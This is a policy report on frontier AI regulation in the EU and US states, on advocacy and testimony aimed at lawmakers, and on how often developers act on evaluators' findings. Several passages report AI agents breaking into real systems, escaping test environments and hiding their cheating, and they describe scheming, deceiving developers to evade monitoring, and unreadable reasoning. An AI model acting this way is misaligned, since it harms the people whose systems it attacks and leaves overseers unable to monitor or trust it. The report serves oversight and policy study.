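Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, after taking comments on a March draft. They offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill. Bengio and Anderljung were among the draft's reviewers, so some of the same people were advising in both California and Europe.

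Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, was already working on a smaller bill, SB 53, and expanded it in July 2025 after the report appeared. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's opening findings cite the governor's working group and repeat several of its principles, so the report is a documented cause of the law. The veto of SB 1047 probably mattered as much, because it showed Wiener what Newsom wouldn't sign.

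| What the report recommended | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Openness about safety practices and testing before release | Included: large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
| Openness about how developers acquire data and what effects their models have after release | Left out |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included, but mainly for employees whose job is to manage the most serious risks |
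| Third-party evaluation | Reduced to disclosure: developers say how far outside evaluators were involved |
| A safe harbour for third-party evaluators | Left out |
| Reporting of harm after release | Narrowed to critical safety incidents, which developers report to the state within 15 days |
| Thresholds that officials can adjust over time | Partly included: a state department recommends updates, but the legislature has to pass them |

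California's SB 53 thus relies much more on trusting AI developers than on verifying their claims. A version of the bill from the summer of 2025 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Instead, the final law requires companies to describe their use of outside evaluators, and a company that uses none can comply by saying so.

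Leaving out the safe harbour may have hurt independent researchers more. Audits depend on an organisation with a contract, but a safe harbour would have covered people without one and required very little paperwork from the companies. Researchers in California still need the companies' goodwill, as they did when Longpre's group wrote its open letter.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stronger bill than California's SB 53. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text close to SB 53. The amended act, S.8828, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

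That bargain removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. The annual audits that Bommasani and colleagues had noted in an earlier version of the bill didn't become law either. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a tighter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

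### How Illinois kept its audits

By 2026, requirements for outside audits had failed in three bills in two states, and looked likely to fail in Illinois too. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to match the California and New York laws to create a "de facto" national standard. An audit requirement would make Illinois's law differ from those two.

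Illinois state representative Daniel Didech had already included audits in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. When audits came up again with SB 315, sponsored by state senator Mary Edly-Allen, legislators looked into whether anyone could carry them out. Didech told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could, and that legislators were therefore comfortable keeping the audit clause. The non-profit Secure AI supported the clause, while the industry group TechNet objected to it.

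The supporters secured the clause by agreeing to amendments that specified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors must protect confidential information. Some of the amendments addressed concerns that Anthropic had raised. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) dates the Senate's vote to 21 May, after four floor amendments, and final adoption to 29 May.

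*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety act on 6 July, and describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The research documented as having helped was the legislators' own inquiry into the supply of auditors, which addressed a practical doubt that a paper on catastrophic risk would have left open.

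#### What SB 315 requires

The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

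Section 10(a)(5) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's published framework to describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and how well its mitigations work. Each time the developer releases a new model, section 10(c)(2)(C) requires it to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Both clauses require disclosure, but neither sets a minimum amount of outside testing. Both closely follow SB 53.

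Section 10(d) also requires each developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Its report must describe any important failures to comply and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

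The auditor checks compliance, not whether a model is safe. Suppose a company's framework requires it to run a biology test before each release and restrict any model that scores above 80%. The auditor would check that the company ran the test and followed the rule, but wouldn't have to repeat the test or judge whether 80% was a sensible limit. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit every year, even though an evaluator working under the EU Code might find its model dangerous.

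Even so, the law firm Cooley (2026) is right to treat the audits as a real change from laws that depend on companies' own documents. Rein's three weeks at Anthropic showed that an outsider can learn a lot from a company's working systems that isn't in its published policies.

#### When the duties start and what a breach costs

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing disclosure statements with the state and the whistleblower rules begin. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, so no audit under the act has taken place yet.

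Only the state's attorney general can enforce the main penalties, and Latham & Watkins (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a first violation would cost at most 0.01% of revenue:

$1 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.0001

The EU's 3% limit would allow a fine of up to $300 million for the same company. The Illinois fines look too small to change a large developer's plans by themselves, although a published report of a violation could hurt the company in court or with its customers.

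### Duties to publish, test, be audited and fix

People often describe all these laws as "AI safety regulation", which hides how different their duties are.

| Duty | European Union | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Companies report mainly to the AI Office | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Much the same, with the framework from 2028 |
| Test | The AI Act requires model evaluations | Companies must carry out the tests their own frameworks promise | As in California and New York |
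| Be checked by outsiders | The Code requires outside tests of models, with two exemptions | Companies only disclose outside checks | An annual audit of compliance from 2028 |
| Fix | Companies must reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can order them to | Companies must make the fixes their own frameworks promise | As in California and New York |

The duty to publish is the most widespread and the least demanding. It becomes stronger when a law also requires the company to follow what it has published. In Illinois, SB 315 makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own framework. Under that law, Anthropic's late tests in 2024 could have led to a penalty.

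The developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause would probably have been legal under this rule. The law would have stopped Anthropic from quietly ignoring the promise while it was in force. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company makes them reasonably and in good faith.

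Only Europe imposes a general duty on AI developers to fix safety problems. Under the Code, a company that finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the model again. The company both sets and applies the criteria for "acceptable", so the duty's effect depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to challenge the company's judgement. No law in the table requires a company to respond to a particular finding from an outside researcher.

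The duties to report incidents also have gaps. In Illinois, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, so lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI would have had to report a similar incident.

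### The federal position in late 2026

No federal law imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an executive order by President Trump that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, developers also promised to work with outside evaluators. The government has not published most of its own evaluation framework.

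In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress in September. The closest to the Illinois law is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, and its sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

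Its chances this year look poor. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that AI bills are sitting in committee while members prepare for the new Congress in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a new law would also have to survive a veto by an administration that wants light regulation. Londono sees this as an opportunity for a modest law.

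House Republican leaders have preferred to leave safety to the companies. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that developers had a corporate responsibility to make AI safe, and he opposed a moratorium. Saunders (2026) notes in *AIPolitics 29* that the House was about to vote that week on who should pay for the power equipment AI needs.

#### What the companies have proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal rules in June 2026. The plans differ most clearly on preemption (a federal law overriding state laws). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI for describing preemption in far more detail than how to measure risk, set thresholds or build up the organisations that assess companies. Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state laws they replaced.

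A federal law passed in 2027 could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one starts, and might replace them with only a duty to publish. SB 315 lets companies comply through equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own. A federal law that preempts SB 315 wouldn't have to meet that condition.

Anthropic's plan also addresses a weakness in the Illinois law, which lets developers choose their own auditors. An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Under the plan, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the government could block dangerous models.

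In November, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Parts of the first two already exist in Europe and some American states. The other three have no real counterpart in the laws above. The last two would restrict how quickly a company can develop more capable AI, even if it published everything and passed every audit.

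*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that few people outside Anthropic welcomed the outline. Some critics thought it was too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called it a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a domestic law would probably need an international agreement alongside it.

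#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks criticized the November plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture". The term describes companies influencing the rules meant to control them in their own favor, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected the threshold to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

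Sacks's position on the threshold has support from the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter. They intended the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models. The American state laws use a threshold ten times higher and apply most of their duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A federal bill with the same revenue limit would address much of Sacks's October objection.

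Amodei's closest reply to the broader charge came in September, before Sacks made it in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this "gets us accused of hype, “doomerism”, or regulatory capture". This acknowledges the accusation but doesn't really answer it. Anthropic's June plan answers it better, because it asks the government to assign the company's evaluators and block its models, and a company looking for easy rules would be unlikely to ask for that.

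But strict rules can also favour the companies that propose them. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and hosts METR, so it would have less to change than a competitor starting from nothing. Legislators can judge the bill without establishing Anthropic's motives, which is hard to do. They can ask which companies the bill covers, what compliance would cost a smaller developer, and whether Anthropic would have to do anything new.

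## What persuades policymakers to act on research?

Legislators in Illinois kept their audit clause once they knew that someone could carry out the audits. They already had a bill in front of them, but most research never gets that far. The American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some issues get there. He spent four years interviewing people in and around the US government about health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and concluded that three things have to coincide.

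Before officials act, they must see a situation as a problem they ought to deal with, which often happens after a disaster. Specialists must also have a workable proposal ready, usually after years of circulating and revising it. And the politics must be favourable, perhaps because a new government has taken office or the public mood has shifted. When all three conditions are met, there is what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so anyone who starts writing a proposal after one has opened will probably be too late. People who succeed tend to keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem comes up.

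### From Bletchley to Paris and back

In November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By early 2025 the series had become the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests several possible reasons for the shift, including changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI. In Kingdon's terms, the politics had changed, even though nobody had shown in the meantime that AI was safe.

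Policymakers' interest returned in 2026, after AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI" on 30 September. Two weeks later Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Washington by early December, and reported that a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Senators from both parties had also pressed the White House for a comprehensive approach to AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*).

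The incidents are a documented cause of at least some of this. The Senate hearing was largely about the Hugging Face break-in. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also cites agents that escaped from test environments and got into government systems. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including weak powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a dangerous system.

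Recognising the problem was not enough to produce a law in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

Kingdon's account also fits some places better than others. California passed SB 53 seven months after the Paris summit, when official interest was supposedly at its lowest, and Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement two months before the Hugging Face break-in. Each government seems to have its own policy window, so a researcher who gave up on policy after Paris would have missed two of the main American laws. It is also too easy to identify a window in hindsight for any law that passed. The model is more useful for identifying what a stalled proposal lacks than for predicting when it will succeed.

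### Working through a quiet period

Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends three approaches for when governments aren't interested. The most obvious is to make better arguments to more people, either decision-makers or members of the public who might pressure them. This assumes that people would care more if they knew more, which Whittlestone considers reasonable up to a point.

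Another approach is to accept the current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risks while serving a goal the government already has. Whittlestone gives three examples: technology that defends against AI risks, such as faster vaccine development; government teams that can test and monitor AI; and preparation for a crisis. The policy must really serve the other goal, because officials who discover that it was a pretext are unlikely to trust whoever proposed it again.

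The third approach is to write proposals now for when more people want them. A proposal that no minister would consider today may be useful the week after an accident.

Narayan's announcement in October looks a lot like Whittlestone's second list. The minister promised to strengthen government cyber defences using frontier AI, set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider how a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament could better protect essential services. He also praised the UK AI Security Institute's testing. There is no evidence that Whittlestone's article influenced any of this, but the similarity suggests which proposals a government finds easy to accept. All three promises help the country withstand an incident, and none directly limits what a developer may build.

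### ControlAI's briefings

The advocacy group ControlAI took the first approach in the middle of the quiet period. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting more than 70 British lawmakers from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI started with no contacts, so it wrote to lawmakers and kept writing when they didn't answer. Two of its staff led most of the briefings, which lasted about 45 minutes.

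García Martínez advises briefers to start by showing lawmakers a 2023 statement that calls reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, along with the names of the scientists and AI company chiefs who signed it. Briefers should not open with the bare claim that AI could wipe out humanity, because an unknown adviser would then have to prove it. Next, they should explain that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, and compare AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe before people use them.

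Research played a supporting role. The main example was a 2024 Apollo Research paper on scheming. García Martínez recommends presenting it through a two-minute video and an article in The Times. Lawmakers often asked to keep the press cuttings.

About 80–85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. One aide said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so the office rarely had anyone with time to study AI.

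British politicians are generally polite to visitors, so García Martínez judged the meetings by what lawmakers did afterwards. ControlAI asked each lawmaker to publicly support its *Campaign Statement*. The statement describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Its opening sentence commits signatories to very little, since it only records what experts have said about extinction. One in three lawmakers supported the statement, although people had told ControlAI at the start that no lawmaker would accept such strong wording.

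#### Newer figures

By May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters in the British legislatures after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three staff did the briefings. Of the politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before a meeting, 48.5% signed. That looks like an improvement on the earlier rate of one in three, though that figure may have included politicians who were already supporters. Both rates probably overstate how persuadable Parliament is, because politicians who accept a meeting about AI are likely to be more open to the message than those who ignore the email.

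The article compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and the table below shows the three most useful here. The yearly rates are simple averages.

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time | Signatures per year | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | A statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 246 | About 5.5 years | 45 | Support for a climate and nature bill |
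| People's Pledge | 87 | About 12 months | 87 | Support for a referendum on EU membership |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

ControlAI did well for a team of three with an unfamiliar cause. However, members of a group that works with ControlAI chose the comparisons, and a sceptic might pick different ones. Signatures are also only an intermediate result. Eighteen months after its launch, the Big Ask had a climate bill in the government's programme. By the same stage, ControlAI's supporters had secured two debates in the House of Lords and proposed amending the cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency.

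ControlAI had a draft bill ready when the incidents happened. On 8 September, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support the bill. The government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes a similar effort in the United States.

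The method's main weakness so far is probably that ControlAI has mostly persuaded backbenchers, who can ask for a law, while ministers largely decide which laws pass. The group did brief the prime minister's office and give it a full draft bill. But in lgonza's comparison, ministers met with the AI industry and its supporters at least 530 times over roughly the same 16 months, and with ControlAI about once.

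ControlAI has also expanded abroad, and by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in total (Andrea, 2026, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). In Canada, a single staff member has briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025, and more than 40 parliamentarians support a public statement (Ishual, 2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*). ControlAI credits its work with prompting parliamentary hearings. But *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, a history of another Canadian group, describes the same gap as in Britain: many politicians have attended briefings and expressed sincere concern, but superintelligence is not yet a political priority in Ottawa.

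### Putting a technical result to senators

Testimony reaches fewer people than a round of briefings, but legislators have already chosen the subject and they respond in public. At the Senate hearing, Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had to explain scheming to a subcommittee on disaster management. Apollo's papers measure how often a model deceives in a particular test, but in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) calls scheming a new kind of insider threat, in which a model appears to help its user while covertly working against them. People who work on homeland security already worry about disloyal employees, so the comparison gave the senators a familiar way to start thinking about scheming.

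Hobbhahn also chose figures that need little background. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude also leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures support the part of the argument that AI is becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to control it. A listener could easily mistake them for evidence of scheming, though neither measures deception.

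One exchange probably conveyed more than the figures. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret, and Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He explained that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was partly not English and that people couldn't fully understand. He admitted that nobody had a reliable way to monitor such reasoning, and training other models to translate it seemed to him "a very brittle solution".

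Hobbhahn then asked for independent evaluations throughout development, stronger monitoring, and protection of people's ability to inspect models' reasoning. His testimony put the findings on the record, but the senators decided for themselves which problems those findings related to. The chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making companies pay for the damage their systems cause. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not slow down if the United States did, while Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

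Two other witnesses took different approaches. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, presented METR's role as giving policymakers reliable facts about what AI systems had done. He described, for example, how agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to hide their cheating. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, spent more time on the future. He warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence, and put the chance that they would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Senators needed both kinds of testimony, since they can't learn what might happen next from an incident report alone, and can more easily dismiss a forecast when nothing has gone wrong yet. No published evidence ties a later bill to any one witness.

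### Is the shortage one of will, text or evidence?

People who want AI policy to change disagree about what is holding it up, and therefore about where to spend money and staff.

#### Political will

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that good proposals already exist but governments neither adopt nor enforce them. According to the essay, most senior policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. It cites figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on 97 senior European Commission meetings about AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

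The essay also cites an estimate that the United States has about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates in AI governance, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. Its author wants at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. A single meeting rarely changes a policymaker's mind, so the extra advocates would let policymakers hear the message repeatedly from different people. The author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and discloses that interest.

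The number of meetings measures access to policymakers, not influence on the outcome. The EU passed its AI Act even though industry had more meetings, and its Code of Practice later required outside evaluations. Civil society might have achieved more with more meetings, but we can't tell from these figures. The Canadian survey of academics is better evidence that contact helps, since the largest drop-off came at the first step, sending results to users. The signatures ControlAI gathered also suggest this, at least for backbenchers.

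The CeSIA essay argues that an event changes policy only if people already know what it means, so advocates can't just wait for an accident to make their case, as is often suggested. When Claude Mythos appeared earlier in 2026, the officials the essay's author met took cyber risk more seriously but went no further, and some asked whether it was just hype. The essay predates the Hugging Face break-in, which was a stronger warning than its author expected. Senators did understand that warning, but METR had investigated the attack and could explain it to them, and researchers had been describing scheming for years, so the episode is weak evidence for waiting.

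It also complicates the choice between papers and advocacy. García Martínez relied on an Apollo paper, and the head of CeSIA uses an Anthropic study of misaligned agents in every presentation to policymakers. Advocates with nothing new to show would presumably find it harder to get a second meeting. The essay accepts this and recommends some kinds of research, especially demonstrations of risk and studies of what changes officials' minds. Its evidence makes a good case for hiring more advocates, but not for any particular ratio of advocacy to research.

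#### Usable legal text

Others think too few proposals are drafted as text that policymakers or companies could adopt. A busy legislator can do more with a three-page bill than with a long paper that compares options. GovAI proposed in 2020 that AI companies commit to sharing any enormous profits with the rest of humanity, but five years later there was apparently no sample clause for a company to put in its charter. People who want developers to carry insurance have often not specified how much cover developers would need or which harms it would include.

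Drafting a bill also exposes problems that researchers can skip in a paper. When a Washington advocacy group wrote a model bill, congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed office. The group asked NIST, the American standards agency, and learned that the agency did not want to enforce AI safety rules. The group then settled on a new office in the Commerce Department. The three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would also put a new regulator there, though there is no evidence that they drew on the group's draft.

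A finished bill can spread quickly, as when New York's legislators adopted much of California's law. But a sufficiently detailed proposal can be enough, because legislatures employ professional drafters who can turn it into a bill. Good drafting also can't overcome a government's refusal. California's governor vetoed a complete bill in 2024, and the British government has turned down ControlAI's bill. Bill text seems to matter most when policymakers are already willing to act, so there is reason to write it early but not to expect much from it until then.

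#### Evidence

A third group thinks nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. In *AI safety*, a briefing for British MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The American policy writer Dean Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but, according to the CeSIA essay, fears that hasty rules will lock in the wrong approach. The AI Act's computing threshold could be an early example, because it may turn out to be far too broad.

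The head of CeSIA replies that delay is also a gamble, and a bad one if the chance of AI taking over is close to 50%. That argument will persuade only people who accept the estimate, and much of the disagreement with Ball is about that estimate. A better reply is that some rules produce the missing evidence. Requiring companies to report incidents or let outsiders test their models would show whether stricter rules were necessary, and the requirement would be relatively easy to repeal if they weren't.

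The objection is therefore much stronger against some proposals than others. The 2026 incidents are good evidence that AI agents can attack real systems against their developers' wishes, which is enough to justify incident reporting. They are weaker evidence that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, the claim Sobel's proposed ban depends on, and methods for measuring such risks are still immature.

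The most important shortage seems to vary by country. Britain has had the incidents, the institute's test results and a draft bill, but its government still hasn't agreed on what it wants. Washington now has three bills, and Hashim and colleagues consider it a remarkable shift that none would override stricter state laws. The bills' sponsors mainly lack votes and time in Congress. Another paper on the dangers of AI would probably help less in either capital than a few more ministers or committee chairs who wanted to act.

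### What campaigning costs a researcher

Officials find an evaluator's results useful partly because the evaluator doesn't seem to want a particular answer. Once researchers campaign for a law, opponents can accuse them of designing their tests to support it. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists can make international talks less political because they are comfortable admitting uncertainty. But researchers can lose credibility even without campaigning. The same paper warns that some scientists bring their own politics into their work, and that politicians may reframe or blame "independent" experts to suit themselves.

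Nobody seems to have measured how large the loss is. The head of CeSIA considers the danger real, having found that international institutions invite the think tank to technical meetings partly because they don't see it as a campaign group. One solution is for some organisations to do research and others to campaign, roughly as METR and ControlAI do. Apollo's position is more awkward because it carries out evaluations and offers a monitoring product, and Hobbhahn asked senators for more evaluations and more monitoring. His advice may be sound, but senators would be right to consider that Apollo could benefit from it.

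Caution about what officials will accept can also weaken a submission. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials would stop reading if the submission named a risk the officials didn't believe in, so the final text repeatedly mentioned "unacceptable risks" without naming any. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then sent its own submission.

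## How often do companies and governments act on evaluators' findings?

The cases described so far don't show how often findings lead to action, because people are more likely to write about the findings that do. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to work out the rate in a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then looked for public evidence that a company or government had responded.

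### Which findings the study counted

The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, about two and a half per report. The researchers narrowed the list because many such findings can't be used to tell whether companies act on evaluators' findings. If a model fails to do something dangerous, there is nothing to fix, and if a result concerns chatbots in general, no particular company is responsible for responding.

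| Stage | Findings | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer | 211 | 19% |
| Those that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| Those with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 | 14% |

A finding counted among the 211 only if it pointed to a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss the findings as trivial, but it probably also excludes many ordinary harms, since those frameworks mostly concern catastrophes. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they couldn't adjust them to get a more striking result.

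A company's response counted only if the company had made a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that announces "stronger protections" without describing them would fail this test, and so would one that retrains its model but doesn't mention the evaluator. The response also had to be proportionate to the risk, a judgement on which two careful readers could disagree.

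The definition would exclude some of the better cases in earlier sections. Within 24 hours, Anthropic fixed one of the bugs that David Rein found, but this wouldn't count if only METR had written about it. The changes Anthropic announced after UK AISI tested Mythos 5 wouldn't count as a response to that test either, because Anthropic attributed them to other incidents.

### What the researchers found

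The researchers found no response that met their definition for 154 of the 179 significant findings (86.0%). They conclude that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently, in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. They don't claim that AI companies ignore 86% of serious warnings.

Some companies may not have had time to act. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's role in finding security flaws, reports that the Zero Day Initiative, which passes such flaws on to software makers, gives them 120 days to fix each one. By that standard, any finding that reached a company after 21 July 2026 was still within its deadline when the Belfer Center published the study. But only the last six weeks of the 42-month period fall after that date, so a lack of time can't explain most of the 154.

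The 14% may also include fixes that don't work, since a company can document a mitigation that nobody else has tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI couldn't properly run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" of GPT-5.5. Even if OpenAI had credited the institute with every change, outsiders would still have had to take OpenAI's word that the changes worked.

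#### What governments did

The researchers also looked for policy uptake, meaning a documented use of a finding by a government or other public body. They found it for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

Governments might therefore look slightly more responsive than companies, but the standard for them was lower. Government uptake could be nonbinding, whereas a company had to change something and credit the finding. Citation is only the third of six stages on the ladder of research use that Landry and colleagues applied to Canadian academics, and it may be purely symbolic.

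One binding action in three and a half years looks very low, partly because legislators rarely base a law on a single test result. California's SB 53 cites the governor's working group, which drew on a large body of research, so a study that examines findings one at a time would struggle to credit any one evaluation. Laws also take time, and the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing came a month after the study's last reports.

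Still, this number is easier to trust than the company figure, because a company can fix a model without telling anyone, while a government can't easily bind a company in secret. The unpublished American framework for evaluating models is a reason for some caution, but if regulators had often ordered developers to fix particular faults, the researchers would probably have found more than one case.

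### Fixes that nobody announced

Suppose companies privately fixed a share *s* of the 154 findings because of the evaluators' work. The true response rate would then be:

true rate = 0.14 + 0.86*s*

The true rate is 31% if *s* is 20%, 57% if *s* is 50%, and 83% if *s* is 80%. For the true rate to exceed 50%, companies would have had to fix 65 of the 154 findings privately.

Nobody outside the companies knows *s*, and a company can have legitimate reasons to keep quiet. Describing a new filter may help people get around it, and admitting a fault may help someone suing the company. The company may also have replaced the model before anyone wrote about it.

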